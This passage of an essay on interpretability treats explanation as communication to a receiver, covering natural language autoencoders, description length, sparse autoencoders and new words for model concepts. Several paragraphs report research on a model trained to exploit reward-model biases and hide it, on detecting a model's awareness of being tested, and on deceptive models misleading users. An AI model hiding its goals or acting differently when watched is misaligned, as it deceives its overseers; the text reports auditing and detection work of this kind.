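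Reinforcement learning raises the variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of the number of steps adds roughly the same amount, so progress slows over time. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors raised the figure from 0.38 to 0.71, cutting the unexplained variance by more than half.

### A limited number of words

The descriptions must stay under 500 tokens. Within that limit, training looks for the text with the smallest error:

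minimise ‖h − R(z)‖² subject to length(z) < 500 tokens

This version of the rule fixes the length, which also rules out a trivial solution. If the verbalizer could repeat the entire input, the reconstructor could run it through its copy of the target's layers and recover the activation almost exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by taking the activations from passages longer than 500 tokens, although the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input.

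Even when a length limit is stated in tokens, the number of bits depends on the receiver. A receiver that treats every token in GPT-2's vocabulary as equally likely needs about 7,800 bits for 500 tokens. The 67-million-parameter model mentioned earlier needs about 3.9 bits per token for ordinary text. A receiver that predicted the descriptions equally well would need just under 2,000 bits for the same 500 tokens.

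Without a penalty for length, much of what the verbalizer writes seems unnecessary. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes NLAs for the model Qwen3-8B with an added penalty for each token. A small penalty made the descriptions about 40% shorter and reduced explained variance by only 0.015. An even smaller penalty made them 28% shorter with no loss of explained variance. Some of the reduction in length comes from terser wording, and the post leaves open how much comes from dropping information the reconstructor did not need.

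A tighter limit can have a similar effect. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that limited descriptions to 150 tokens and added one sentence to every warm-start summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer included the sentence in every description. Reinforcement learning removed it from all descriptions in fewer than 100 of 780 steps, presumably because it used tokens that could have described the activation.

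### What keeps the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable by people, or even to have a meaning related to the activation. Any string of tokens would satisfy it if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

Two additions keep the text in English. The warm start gives both models a common language before reinforcement learning begins. During reinforcement learning, a penalty is applied to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's word choices and those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the new descriptions with a code fitted to the reference model. The penalty therefore discourages wording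 that was improbable under the warm-started verbalizer, but it doesn't directly discourage long descriptions.

Both additions depend on human language only through Claude's summaries. The writing gets steadily worse during training because nothing rewards good prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that much longer training would probably produce a private code, though they found little sign of one. Readable text can also be false. An NLA warm-started on deliberately false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one.

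### What the reconstructor knows that a person doesn't

A person who reads the word "rabbit" knows what a rabbit is, but not how the target represents one. The reconstructor contains the target's own early and middle layers. These turn the word into numbers much as the target does, and they also carry the target's other associations with rabbits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this knowledge to change a poem. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the target's activation. The model usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead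 of "rabbit", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time. A person could edit the text, but only a receiver with the target's concepts could translate the edit into a change in the activation.

This shared background is large. If a reconstructor for Gemma-3-27B keeps two-thirds of the parameters, it has about 18 billion of them, or 144 billion bits at 8 bits each. That is over 900 times the size of the GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 features. The description can be short partly because the receiver already has most of the model it describes.

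Words may therefore be very useful to the reconstructor without telling a person anything. With the heaviest length penalty on Qwen3-8B, the verbalizer usually wrote only the last few words of the input. These are very useful to a receiver that can process them as the target did, but a researcher already has the input and learns nothing from them.

The model that writes the text apparently doesn't need to share the target's weights. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model described the activations of larger models better than verbalizers built from those larger models did. *SAEVerbalizer* uses an adapter to convert one language model's features into a form that another can describe. But these results concern the sender. A reconstructor built from an unrelated model would still have to learn the target's associations during training.

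### Can one model convey a concept to another?

NLAs test whether a receiver can recover an activation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a receiver can recover a concept. A transmitter model gets a prompt, such as one asking whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels a set of texts yes or no. A receiver model sees the texts and labels but not the prompt, and writes a prompt meant to produce the same labels. The transmitter then applies both prompts to new texts.

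The score is the mutual information between the two new sets of labels, which is the number of bits per label that knowing one set saves when encoding the other. If half the labels are yes and the two sets agree on every text, the score is 1 bit. If the disagreements are symmetric, agreement on 90% of the texts gives 0.53 bits, 75% gives 0.19, and 50% gives none. Spangher and colleagues compare the effects of the two prompts rather than their wording because a receiver can pick up vocabulary from the examples and write a prompt that sounds right but doesn't work.

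They ran the test on 1,270 concepts, mostly criteria for judging writing, with every pairing of 14 models from five families. For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They looked at how well one model could convey each concept to another as the models became more capable.

| Result | Concepts | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
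| As good as the simple rules | 321 | local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline |
| Still improving | 884 | patterns across a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levelled off below the simple rules | 65 | social knowledge, such as a community's in-jokes |

Using more labelled examples or GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, did not raise performance on any of the 65 concepts to the level of the simple rules. Other models may still do better, and so may people. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28 of these. In the other two groups, 679 concepts had such studies, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them. Each kind of receiver thus has its own difficult concepts, though the studies tested whether people agree when they know the criterion, which is different from recovering it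 from labels.

Within each criterion, prompts with higher mutual information tended to match human labels better, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.68. But the amounts of information are small. In one comparison, Llama-70B recovered 0.043 bits on average over all concepts, which corresponds to agreement on about 62% of evenly divided labels. It recovered more, 0.076 bits, on the concepts that had levelled off, so the concepts that stop improving are not always the ones that get across worst now. The classification of individual concepts is also uncertain. When Spangher and colleagues resampled the data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of ending up in the same group.

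The experiment also shows that the best message depends on the receiver. Models with up to 3 billion parameters did no better than chance with any form of message, even for the simple rules. At 7 billion, an explanation of how the concept works was best for 47% of concepts. At 70 billion, the longest form, with a name, definition, explanation and examples, was best for 66%. The larger model could make use of more words, though one might expect a receiver with more background to need fewer. A concept's name was enough for some model families, while others needed the definition. Spangher and colleagues conclude that this depends on the receiver and not on the concept.

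### The case for a model receiver

People could not grade explanations at the scale that SAEs require. At one minute per passage and five passages per label, grading labels for a million features would take a person about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Writing a million labels costs about $200 at the prices Paulo and colleagues give, and scoring them by fuzzing costs about $6,800. A model is also easier to use in repeated experiments. Researchers can give it a new label for the same passages without the previous label influencing the result, whereas a person would remember the previous one.

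When the receiver is a model, researchers also don't need to know the answers in advance. Many earlier methods trained models to answer questions about activations, but only questions the researchers could already answer. An NLA's description can include something nobody thought to ask about. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language.

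The strongest practical evidence comes from a test in which an AI agent had to discover another model's hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it identified exploiting these biases as the common motive behind behaviours such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

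This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, and mainly helped the auditor connect them to their cause. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The researchers had also built the NLA from the target itself, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents, and a description could draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. That would not matter much to an auditor looking for the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions are faithful to single activations.

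In this test, an AI agent was the actual user of the explanations, not a stand-in for anyone else. A model is also the user in Anthropic's checks for whether Claude recognises that it is being tested. Researchers generate NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript, and another model looks for signs that Claude recognises the test. Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model on 97% of them. The method found signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Each description can be up to 500 tokens long, so the descriptions for a single transcript can total 25,000 tokens, and the researchers mostly see only the resulting percentages.

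## Fourth view: the receiver is a particular person

An AI agent can read thousands of descriptions of a model, but a person usually has to decide, for example, whether to release the model or appeal against its verdict. People differ in what they know and what they want to find out. *GFGE* (2026) summarises a common view in philosophy and psychology that the recipient's beliefs, expectations and background knowledge shape an explanation. If this also holds for explanations of neural networks, we have to specify who an explanation is for before we can call it the best one.

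Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation depends on the interpreter in two ways. They call it *theory-laden* because it depends on the interpreter's concepts and priors, and on the kinds of explanation that person finds easy. They also call it *value-laden* because it depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, similarly separated people's knowledge from their needs instead of sorting people by job or expertise.

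### Concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that SAEs rely on human theory even though nobody labels the training data, because anyone who trains one assumes that few features are active at once and that each is a direction in the space of activations. The choice of SAE adds further assumptions. Two popular types discard weakly active features, which makes sense only if a feature is rarely both weak and important. Some such assumptions are unavoidable, because no method can separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without a prior idea of how the data are structured.

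This argument shows that every method needs assumptions, but not that the assumptions should match a particular person's. To support that further claim, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a simpler premise, that interpretability researchers want to make explanations for humans. A human interpreter's priors are then part of how the problem is defined, just as the sailor's concepts were in the example of the sailing neuron.

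The argument that explanations are value-laden rests on precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim they call Dmitry's Koan: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The most precise explanation would include a lot of noise, so someone has to decide how much detail is enough. Someone who only wants to steer the model roughly might accept a short, approximate explanation, while someone who has to guarantee its safety might need a much longer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the maxim to the choice of metric, because precision can mean, for example, closeness to the model's activations or to its predictions.

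The truth of an explanation does not become relative in this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it carries out, and they measure faithfulness against these. The interpreter's concepts and aims decide which faithful explanation is best, but not which explanations are faithful. (The claim that there is only one ideal explanation is hard to square with the parameter decompositions described earlier, which found partly different components on each run. The distinction between faithful and best does not depend on it.)

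### Teaching the receiver new concepts

A person's concepts can also change. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, describes interpretability as a two-way communication problem between the model and the interpreter. A good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde argues that current methods concentrate on faithfulness and neglect the interpreter and the communication. Ayonrinde proposes *concept enrichment*, which uses the model's own representations to teach the interpreter new and useful concepts.

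The paper proposes two ways to do this. *Pre-explanation learning* teaches the concepts before the explanation starts, and *mechanistic Socratic explanation* develops them through questions and answers during it. Both add to the receiver's shared background so that later messages can be shorter.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran an experiment close to pre-explanation learning. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched its activations for concepts, in the form of directions that correspond to plans. They kept the concepts that another AI agent could learn from examples and that were better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of them.

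Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's move and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts. Nobody defined the concepts in words. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black will want to drive it off with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen at once. The detour helps because Black's pawn move leaves a weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four positions but in two of the four new ones.

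All four players improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Their scores correspond to a combined 13 correct moves out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study had no comparison group without the lesson, the later positions may have been easier, and the smallest improvement was one more correct move. But the scores may understate what the players had learned, because a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

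Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters as the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is slightly beyond what they can do alone. An average club player might need much longer lessons to learn the same concepts, or might never learn them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that a model has *alien* concepts, which affect its behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms. No amount of teaching would enable a person to understand such a concept. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand everything important, or in a weaker version most of it, about how certain kinds of intelligence behave. They give no arguments for it, but they think interpretability research would have little hope if even the weaker version were false.

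### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned patterns without getting names for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models need new words for the concepts they do not share. Without a word for a concept, a speaker has to explain it "in a paragraph or a book each time." Speakers can also combine words into new ones. Someone without the word "house" could still describe a house, but could not easily form "houseboat".

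They suggest that a useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing. A new word can also prevent a false sense of familiarity. When researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the sentiment neuron. A newly coined name would have reminded readers that the model's concept may differ from the human one.

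Critics may say that existing words are enough because they can be combined to describe anything. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but expect the descriptions to be long and cumbersome. The disagreement is therefore mainly about length, and a new word is worth having only if people will use it often.

They tested the idea on Google's Gemma by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents that word, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One such word was meant to make Gemma follow instructions about length. Gemma never produced a response of the requested length without the word, but it did so much more often with it.

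Another word was meant to make responses more varied. When Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found the number only about 20% of the time, while ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

In both of these tests, people conveyed a concept to a model. A third word was meant to do the reverse and convey to people what Gemma considers a good response. When asked for "extremely good" responses with this word in place of "good", Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, slightly higher than the 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Reading the responses gave the researchers some idea of what Gemma rated highly, which tended to be effusive language. But they did not test whether people who learned the word could predict Gemma's ratings.

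In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They then asked Gemma what each word meant. To check its answers, they replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's description or synonym and measured how far Gemma's behaviour moved from its usual level towards that of the training examples.

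| Wording in the prompt | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A description of several sentences | 83% |
| The best one-word synonym | 39% |
| The first one-word synonym | 25% |

These results fit the argument about length. The descriptions worked almost as well as the trained words but were several sentences long, and single English words usually worked much worse.

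However, the receiver in this test is again a model. One synonym that Gemma gave for its single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response from Gemini, a larger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A description that passes this test may therefore mean little to a person, or mean something different.

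### Explanation through dialogue

A teacher can ask what a student already knows, which isn't possible in a written explanation. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argued that explanations should be interactive for this reason. Even a system with an accurate picture of its user will leave some questions unanswered, so the user should be able to ask for more detail, restrict the explanation to certain cases or change its vocabulary.

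Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to take the initiative in such conversations. In what they call *agentic interpretability*, the model builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user understand the model. Without this, a model has to guess what to explain or explain everything at length. The user would have to keep repeating, for example, that they aren't familiar with string theory and only want enough for casual conversation.

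In one of the paper's examples, a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge teaches a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. The model finds the limit of what the player can do, introduces and names one new concept, and makes up puzzles to practise it. Another example is an "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter parts of a model while it explains the effects. The examples are all hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

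Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that models often cannot correctly explain their own behaviour. A dialogue may miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could use it to mislead the user, so they think direct inspection may be better for safety-critical work. Unlike a circuit diagram, a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, so they suggest that the model write a summary report at the end. But someone who reads only the report has missed the conversation, so a report short enough for the user may be too short for anyone else.

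### When a lesson is worth its length

Teaching a concept is worthwhile only if the receiver will encounter it often enough, as with the novice and the sailing words. So a permanent team of experts should get a different explanation of the same network than a member of the public who needs one answer.

Suppose a bank's lending model has a feature for accounts that run nearly empty just before each payday. The developers call it *pinch*. A full description with all the exceptions takes 60 words. Learning to recognise it takes 20 worked cases of 300 words each, or 6,000 words.

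The developers discuss the feature in bug reports every week. From the 102nd mention onwards, learning the word takes fewer words in total than repeating the description. Once they know the word, they can write "pinch is too strong for seasonal workers" and understand each other at once. This works well as long as the team stays together, because every new member has to learn the word.

A regulator who audits the bank meets the feature perhaps a dozen times. Repeating the description each time takes only 720 words in total, so the lesson isn't worth it. Lessons may still be worthwhile for concepts the regulator meets at many banks, such as a proxy, a harmless-looking measure that stands in for something like race or age. But judges and colleagues who read the audit report won't have had any lessons, so the report has to explain its terms.

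An applicant the bank refuses gets one letter. For this person, the 60-word description is by far the shortest explanation, and it can be shorter still if the exceptions do not apply. The number of applicants makes no difference. If the bank sends the description to 10,000 people, it sends 600,000 words, a hundred times the length of the lesson. But if the letters used "pinch" instead, each recipient would need the lesson, for a total of 60 million words.

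The calculation treats every word as taking the same effort, which is only roughly true, since studying a worked case takes more effort than reading a letter. It also leaves out that the three want to know different things. The University of York's *Interpretability requirements* recommends explaining the model's overall behaviour to developers, so that they can predict and correct its errors, and explaining individual decisions to end-users. The applicant's letter can therefore leave out most of what the developers need, even if the applicant is an expert.

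### The question asked

Sorting people into audiences may still not be enough. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, begins with a developer and a regulator looking at the same plot of how much each input contributed to a decision. Both can read it carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. Faithfulness, sparsity and stability mostly describe how the plot relates to the model, not to either question. An older philosophical theory, the deductive-nomological account, holds that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws. The paper finds the same problem there, since a correct deduction can fail to answer the question someone asked.

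In the bank's case, the developer may ask why the model gave an applicant a lower score than last month. The regulator may ask whether an applicant of another race with the same account would have got the same score. The applicant may ask what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. Any of them could also ask another's question, as the developer might after applying for a loan. In coding terms, the question is part of the shared background, because both sides know it before the answer arrives. A short answer to one question can be useless as an answer to another, even for the same person.

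The paper recommends *hospitality* rather than a separate explanation for each audience. Under hospitality, one record of a decision contains a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions and keeps any disagreements between the answers visible. For example, the developer could see from the record that *pinch* lowered the score most, and the applicant could see that paying off a credit card would be the easiest way to raise it. Without a common record, the applicant might never learn that the second answer leaves out the main cause.

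Such a record is longer than a single tailored explanation, but each person only needs to read the answer to their own question. The added length mostly makes more work for whoever writes and checks the record. The lesson about *pinch* can remain separate, since it adds to what the developers know without changing the record's account of the decision.

### The objection from subjectivity

If the best explanation depends on the receiver, it may seem impossible to compare two explanations or train a system to produce better ones. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) cites Murphy's claim that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. The paper itself describes the lack of a clear definition as an obstacle to designing interpretable models. Kim and colleagues concede that much of the difficulty is real in practice when the explanation is a dialogue.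 Because the user's replies are part of the method, every conversation is different, and researchers can hardly repeat one or isolate what made it work. Even experts from the same school who work on the same project may prefer different ways of learning.

But a quantity that depends on the receiver can still be measured once the receiver is fixed. V-information depends on which rules a receiver can use, and researchers calculate it routinely. For people, Kim and colleagues propose testing whether a user can predict what the model will do in new cases, or whether the user gets better at some task, such as chess. Schut and colleagues ran a similar test with the grandmasters. *Evaluating Explanations* also assumes that explanations can be compared, and proposes criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between two explanations of the same model.

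Explanations and models can also be optimised for a particular receiver. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) names a language-model agent as the receiver and searches for predictive models that it can interpret. The resulting scores correlated strongly with performance on later tasks, but the paper leaves open whether the models are also easier for people to interpret. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests rewarding AI assistants during training for how well a human performs with their help. It adds that another language model could replace the human, which would make training much cheaper but would change the receiver.

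Some difficulties remain even after the receiver is named. A person who has studied one explanation is no longer the same receiver for the next, so a fair comparison needs separate groups of similar people. And if developers do better with one explanation while applicants do better with another, an average over both groups depends on how much weight each group gets. Choosing those weights means deciding how much each group's understanding matters, which no measurement can settle.

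## Does changing the receiver change which explanation is shortest?

The differences between the four views matter in practice only if the shortest explanation depends on the receiver. The same explanation can be shortest for two receivers even if they need very different numbers of bits. For example, if every explanation takes exactly 100 bits more for one receiver than for the other, the order from shortest to longest is the same for both. The order changes only if switching receivers adds more bits to some explanations than to others.

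### When two receivers must agree

Suppose that an explanation x takes A(x) bits for one receiver and B(x) bits for another, and that these two lengths never differ by more than c bits. Suppose also that the first receiver finds x shorter than a rival explanation y, with a gap of g = A(y) − A(x) bits. In the worst case for x, the second receiver needs c bits more for x and c bits fewer for y, so

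B(y) − B(x) ≥ (A(y) − c) − (A(x) + c) = g − 2c

Suppose the two receivers' lengths for any explanation differ by at most c bits. If x is shorter than y by more than 2c bits for the first receiver, it must also be shorter for the second. If the gap is smaller than 2c, either order is possible. For example, with c = 200, if the first receiver needs 300 bits for x and 800 for y, the second needs at most 500 for x and at least 600 for y. But if the first receiver needs only 600 bits for y, the second might need 500 for x and 400 for y.

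The bound allows for the worst case. The order reverses when moving to the second receiver lengthens x by more than g bits beyond what it adds to y. For the sailing neuron, the concept took about 1,551 more bits for the novice than for the sailor, while the spelling rule took the same number for both. That difference exceeded the 50-bit gap, so the order reversed.

The invariance theorem guarantees that a constant c exists for any two universal computers, but it doesn't guarantee that c is small. In *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, Delahaye and Zenil (2008) point out that if one string is simpler than another on some machine, somebody can build another universal machine that reverses the order.

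### Hundreds of bits

Kolmogorov expected the constant to be modest for languages people would actually choose. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote his 1965 remark that estimates from different "reasonable" languages should differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands." He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a single number. This is not a theorem, and Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick one language without being arbitrary.

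If he was right and c is 300 bits, the order of two explanations is certain only when their lengths differ by more than 600 bits. An eight-word label for a feature takes about 125 bits at 15.6 bits per word. Two labels of about this length can't differ by 600 bits, so the theorem can't establish which is shorter. The same is true of two lists that each name the 30 parts of a circuit in about 400 bits.

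Descriptions of whole networks are much longer. At 8 bits per parameter, the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed takes 536 million bits to describe. If one description of it is 1% shorter than another, the gap is more than 5 million bits, and every reasonable language will put the two in the same order. Only the size of the gap matters, so if two descriptions of the network differ by 100 bits, a change of language could reverse their order as easily as it could for two labels.

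The theorem also assumes that both receivers can run any program, which is not true of a person working without aids. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, built a small language out of operations that people find easy, such as printing and repeating symbols. They deliberately made it too weak to recognise the digits of π. Suppose a program for π takes 1,000 bits. A computer then needs about 1,000 bits for the first 10,000 binary digits of π and about 7,232 for the lopsided string of 0s and 1s described earlier. A receiver who can count symbols but cannot compute π needs about 10,000 bits for the digits and still 7,232 for the lopsided string. The lopsided string now has the shorter description, even though the computer's description of π was shorter by more than 6,000 bits.

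Romano and colleagues suspect that every person has a slightly different language. They asked people who understood randomness well to make up random strings, and fitted the language to the patterns in each person's strings. A fit to part of someone's strings predicted the rest better than an average fit to the whole group did. This suggests that individuals differ in which patterns come easily to them, although making up strings is very different from understanding an explanation.

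### Paying for the dictionary

In interpretability, receivers often differ in whether they already have the dictionary. Sending the GPT-2 SAE's dictionary takes 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, the precision that Ayonrinde and colleagues use for the activations. Using the SAE saves that many bits after about 34,000 tokens, slightly sooner than at the 8 bits per number assumed earlier.

The dictionary matters much more in a comparison between two SAEs. Consider a hypothetical SAE with a million features, of which 40 are active on each token. By the formula for the upper bound, it needs

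40 × (7 + log₂ 1,000,000) = 1,077 bits per token

while the smaller SAE needs 1,405. But its dictionary takes 5.4 billion bits. For a receiver who has neither dictionary, the larger SAE gives the shorter total only after about 16 million tokens, or roughly twenty times the length of *War and Peace*.

| Total length in millions of bits | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
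| Raw activations | 54 | 5,376 | 537,600 |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 148 | 1,539 | 140,600 |
| SAE with a million features | 5,387 | 6,453 | 113,100 |

A different explanation is shortest in each column. A receiver who already has both dictionaries would choose the larger SAE from the first token. So would a researcher who leaves the dictionary out of the count, as Mencattini and colleagues do. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* represents such comparisons as straight lines on a graph of total length against the amount of data. Each line starts at the fixed part of the length and rises by the length each example adds, so the lowest line can change as the data grow.

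These totals treat all three descriptions as equally faithful, but the smaller SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations. A receiver who needs the activations at full precision must also get the remaining errors. If the errors are spread evenly, they are about a quarter the size of the original numbers, and each takes about 1.9 fewer bits to send. Features and errors together then take about 5,307 bits per token, only 69 fewer than the raw activations, so the SAE needs about 2 million tokens, instead of 34,000, to save as many bits as its dictionary takes to send. The comparison between the two SAEs also assumes that the larger one would be as accurate as the smaller one, which nobody can check because the larger one is hypothetical.

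### How many examples the learner gets

The amount of data also matters when the receiver is a learner. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* gives an example in which the receiver has to predict whether some hidden positions in a string of d bits contain an odd or even number of 1s (their parity). One representation is the string itself, and the other is a copy of the correct label that is wrong with a fixed probability.

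Suppose each example has a 100-bit string and a copy of its label that is wrong 10% of the time. A receiver who knows the error rate can use the copy at once, and each label then takes 0.469 bits on average, however many examples follow. With the raw strings, each labelled example gives the receiver one equation about the hidden positions, and 100 independent equations determine those positions. Each new label takes about 1 bit until then and none afterwards, so the total stops at about 100 bits. The two codes are equally long at 100/0.469, or about 213 labels. With 50 labels the noisy copy gives the shorter code, at 23 bits against 50, but with 1,000 labels the raw strings do, at about 100 bits against 469.

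This calculation assumes a receiver who can solve 100 equations. A receiver who can't will keep needing about 1 bit per label with the raw strings, and will find the noisy copy shorter for any number of labels.

Similar reversals appear in the paper's experiments on real data. In one, probes classified handwritten digits using the raw pixels, representations from a network trained on small photographs, or representations from an autoencoder trained on the digits. With 60 images, the autoencoder gave the shortest online code, at 94 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 123 for the photograph network and 147 for the pixels. With 31,936 images, the photograph network gave the shortest, at 2,165 nats, compared with about 4,900 and 5,000 for the other two.

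The paper's second experiment used the same part-of-speech task and probe design as Voita and Titov.

| Online code in nats | 461 examples | 474,838 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0 | 885 | 92,403 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 gives the shortest code for the small sample and the longest for the large one. Voita and Titov's ranking of the layers held for all ten probe settings they tried, but every setting used nearly a million words. A receiver with a few hundred labelled words would rank the layers differently. That ranking is right for a receiver who will never have more data, but it is a poor guide to how useful the layers are to someone who has more.

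### Surplus description length

The paper's remedy is surplus description length, in the version that counts only the bits above a target loss. If L(i) is the average length of a new label after i examples and ε is the target, then

surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

With a target of 0.1 nats, layer 1 of ELMo has a surplus of 2,765 nats and layer 2 has a surplus of 7,070. Probes on layer 0 never reached the target, so the paper reports only that its surplus exceeds 40,883 nats. With 461 examples, no layer reached the target, and the method gives three lower bounds and no ranking. This is an improvement over the plain online code, which always produces a ranking, even when there are too few data to support one.

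But the ranking now depends on the target, so the researcher has to know how accurate the receiver needs to be. In the parity example, with a target of 0.469 bits per label, the surplus is 0 for the noisy copy and about 53 bits for the raw strings. With a target of 0.1 bits, the surplus is about 90 bits for the raw strings and infinite for the noisy copy, because its labels never take fewer than 0.469 bits each.

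The surplus also still depends on the learner. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* acknowledges that all the measures it compares depend on the learning algorithm and the form of the probe, and suggests that future work combine several algorithms. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* objects that calculating the surplus takes effectively unlimited data, and that researchers may have no way to find the best achievable loss, which one version uses as its baseline. The excess description length needs neither, but it measures what the model learned in one training run rather than what it would take to reach a standard set in advance.

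### Rankings that stay the same

Some comparisons give the same result for many receivers. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) compared representations on 28 language tasks, using the best probe for each representation. They chose the probe by its *evidence*, which is the probability it assigns to all the correct labels, averaged over the weight settings considered possible before training. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a code length, so the probe with the highest evidence is also the receiver with the shortest message.

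Different representations did best with different probes. A linear probe was enough for random representations, but BERT sometimes needed a more complicated one. Immer and colleagues therefore warn that comparing representations with a single fixed probe can mislead. In some earlier studies, random representations had beaten trained ones, but this never happened once each representation had its own best probe. More surprisingly, the older fastText vectors did better than BERT on some tasks about word forms and grammar.

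Letting the sender choose the receiver adds very little to the message. If both sides agree on a list of 64 probes, naming one takes 6 bits, so the total is at most 6 bits longer than the shortest message that any probe on the list allows. This is a sensible way to compare representations for someone who can use any of the probes, but a short message for a larger network doesn't help someone who can only use a linear probe.

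Delahaye and Zenil tested whether two kinds of very simple computer rank strings by simplicity in the same order. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 elementary cellular automata, which update a row of cells by looking at each cell and its two neighbours. They counted how often each kind of machine produced each string of three bits. Strings that many programs produce tend to have short programs, so the counts give a ranking by simplicity. The two rankings matched after strings that are mirror images or negatives of each other were grouped together. This fits Kolmogorov's expectation, but the evidence is weak because grouping leaves only three classes of strings, and two random rankings of three items match one time in six.

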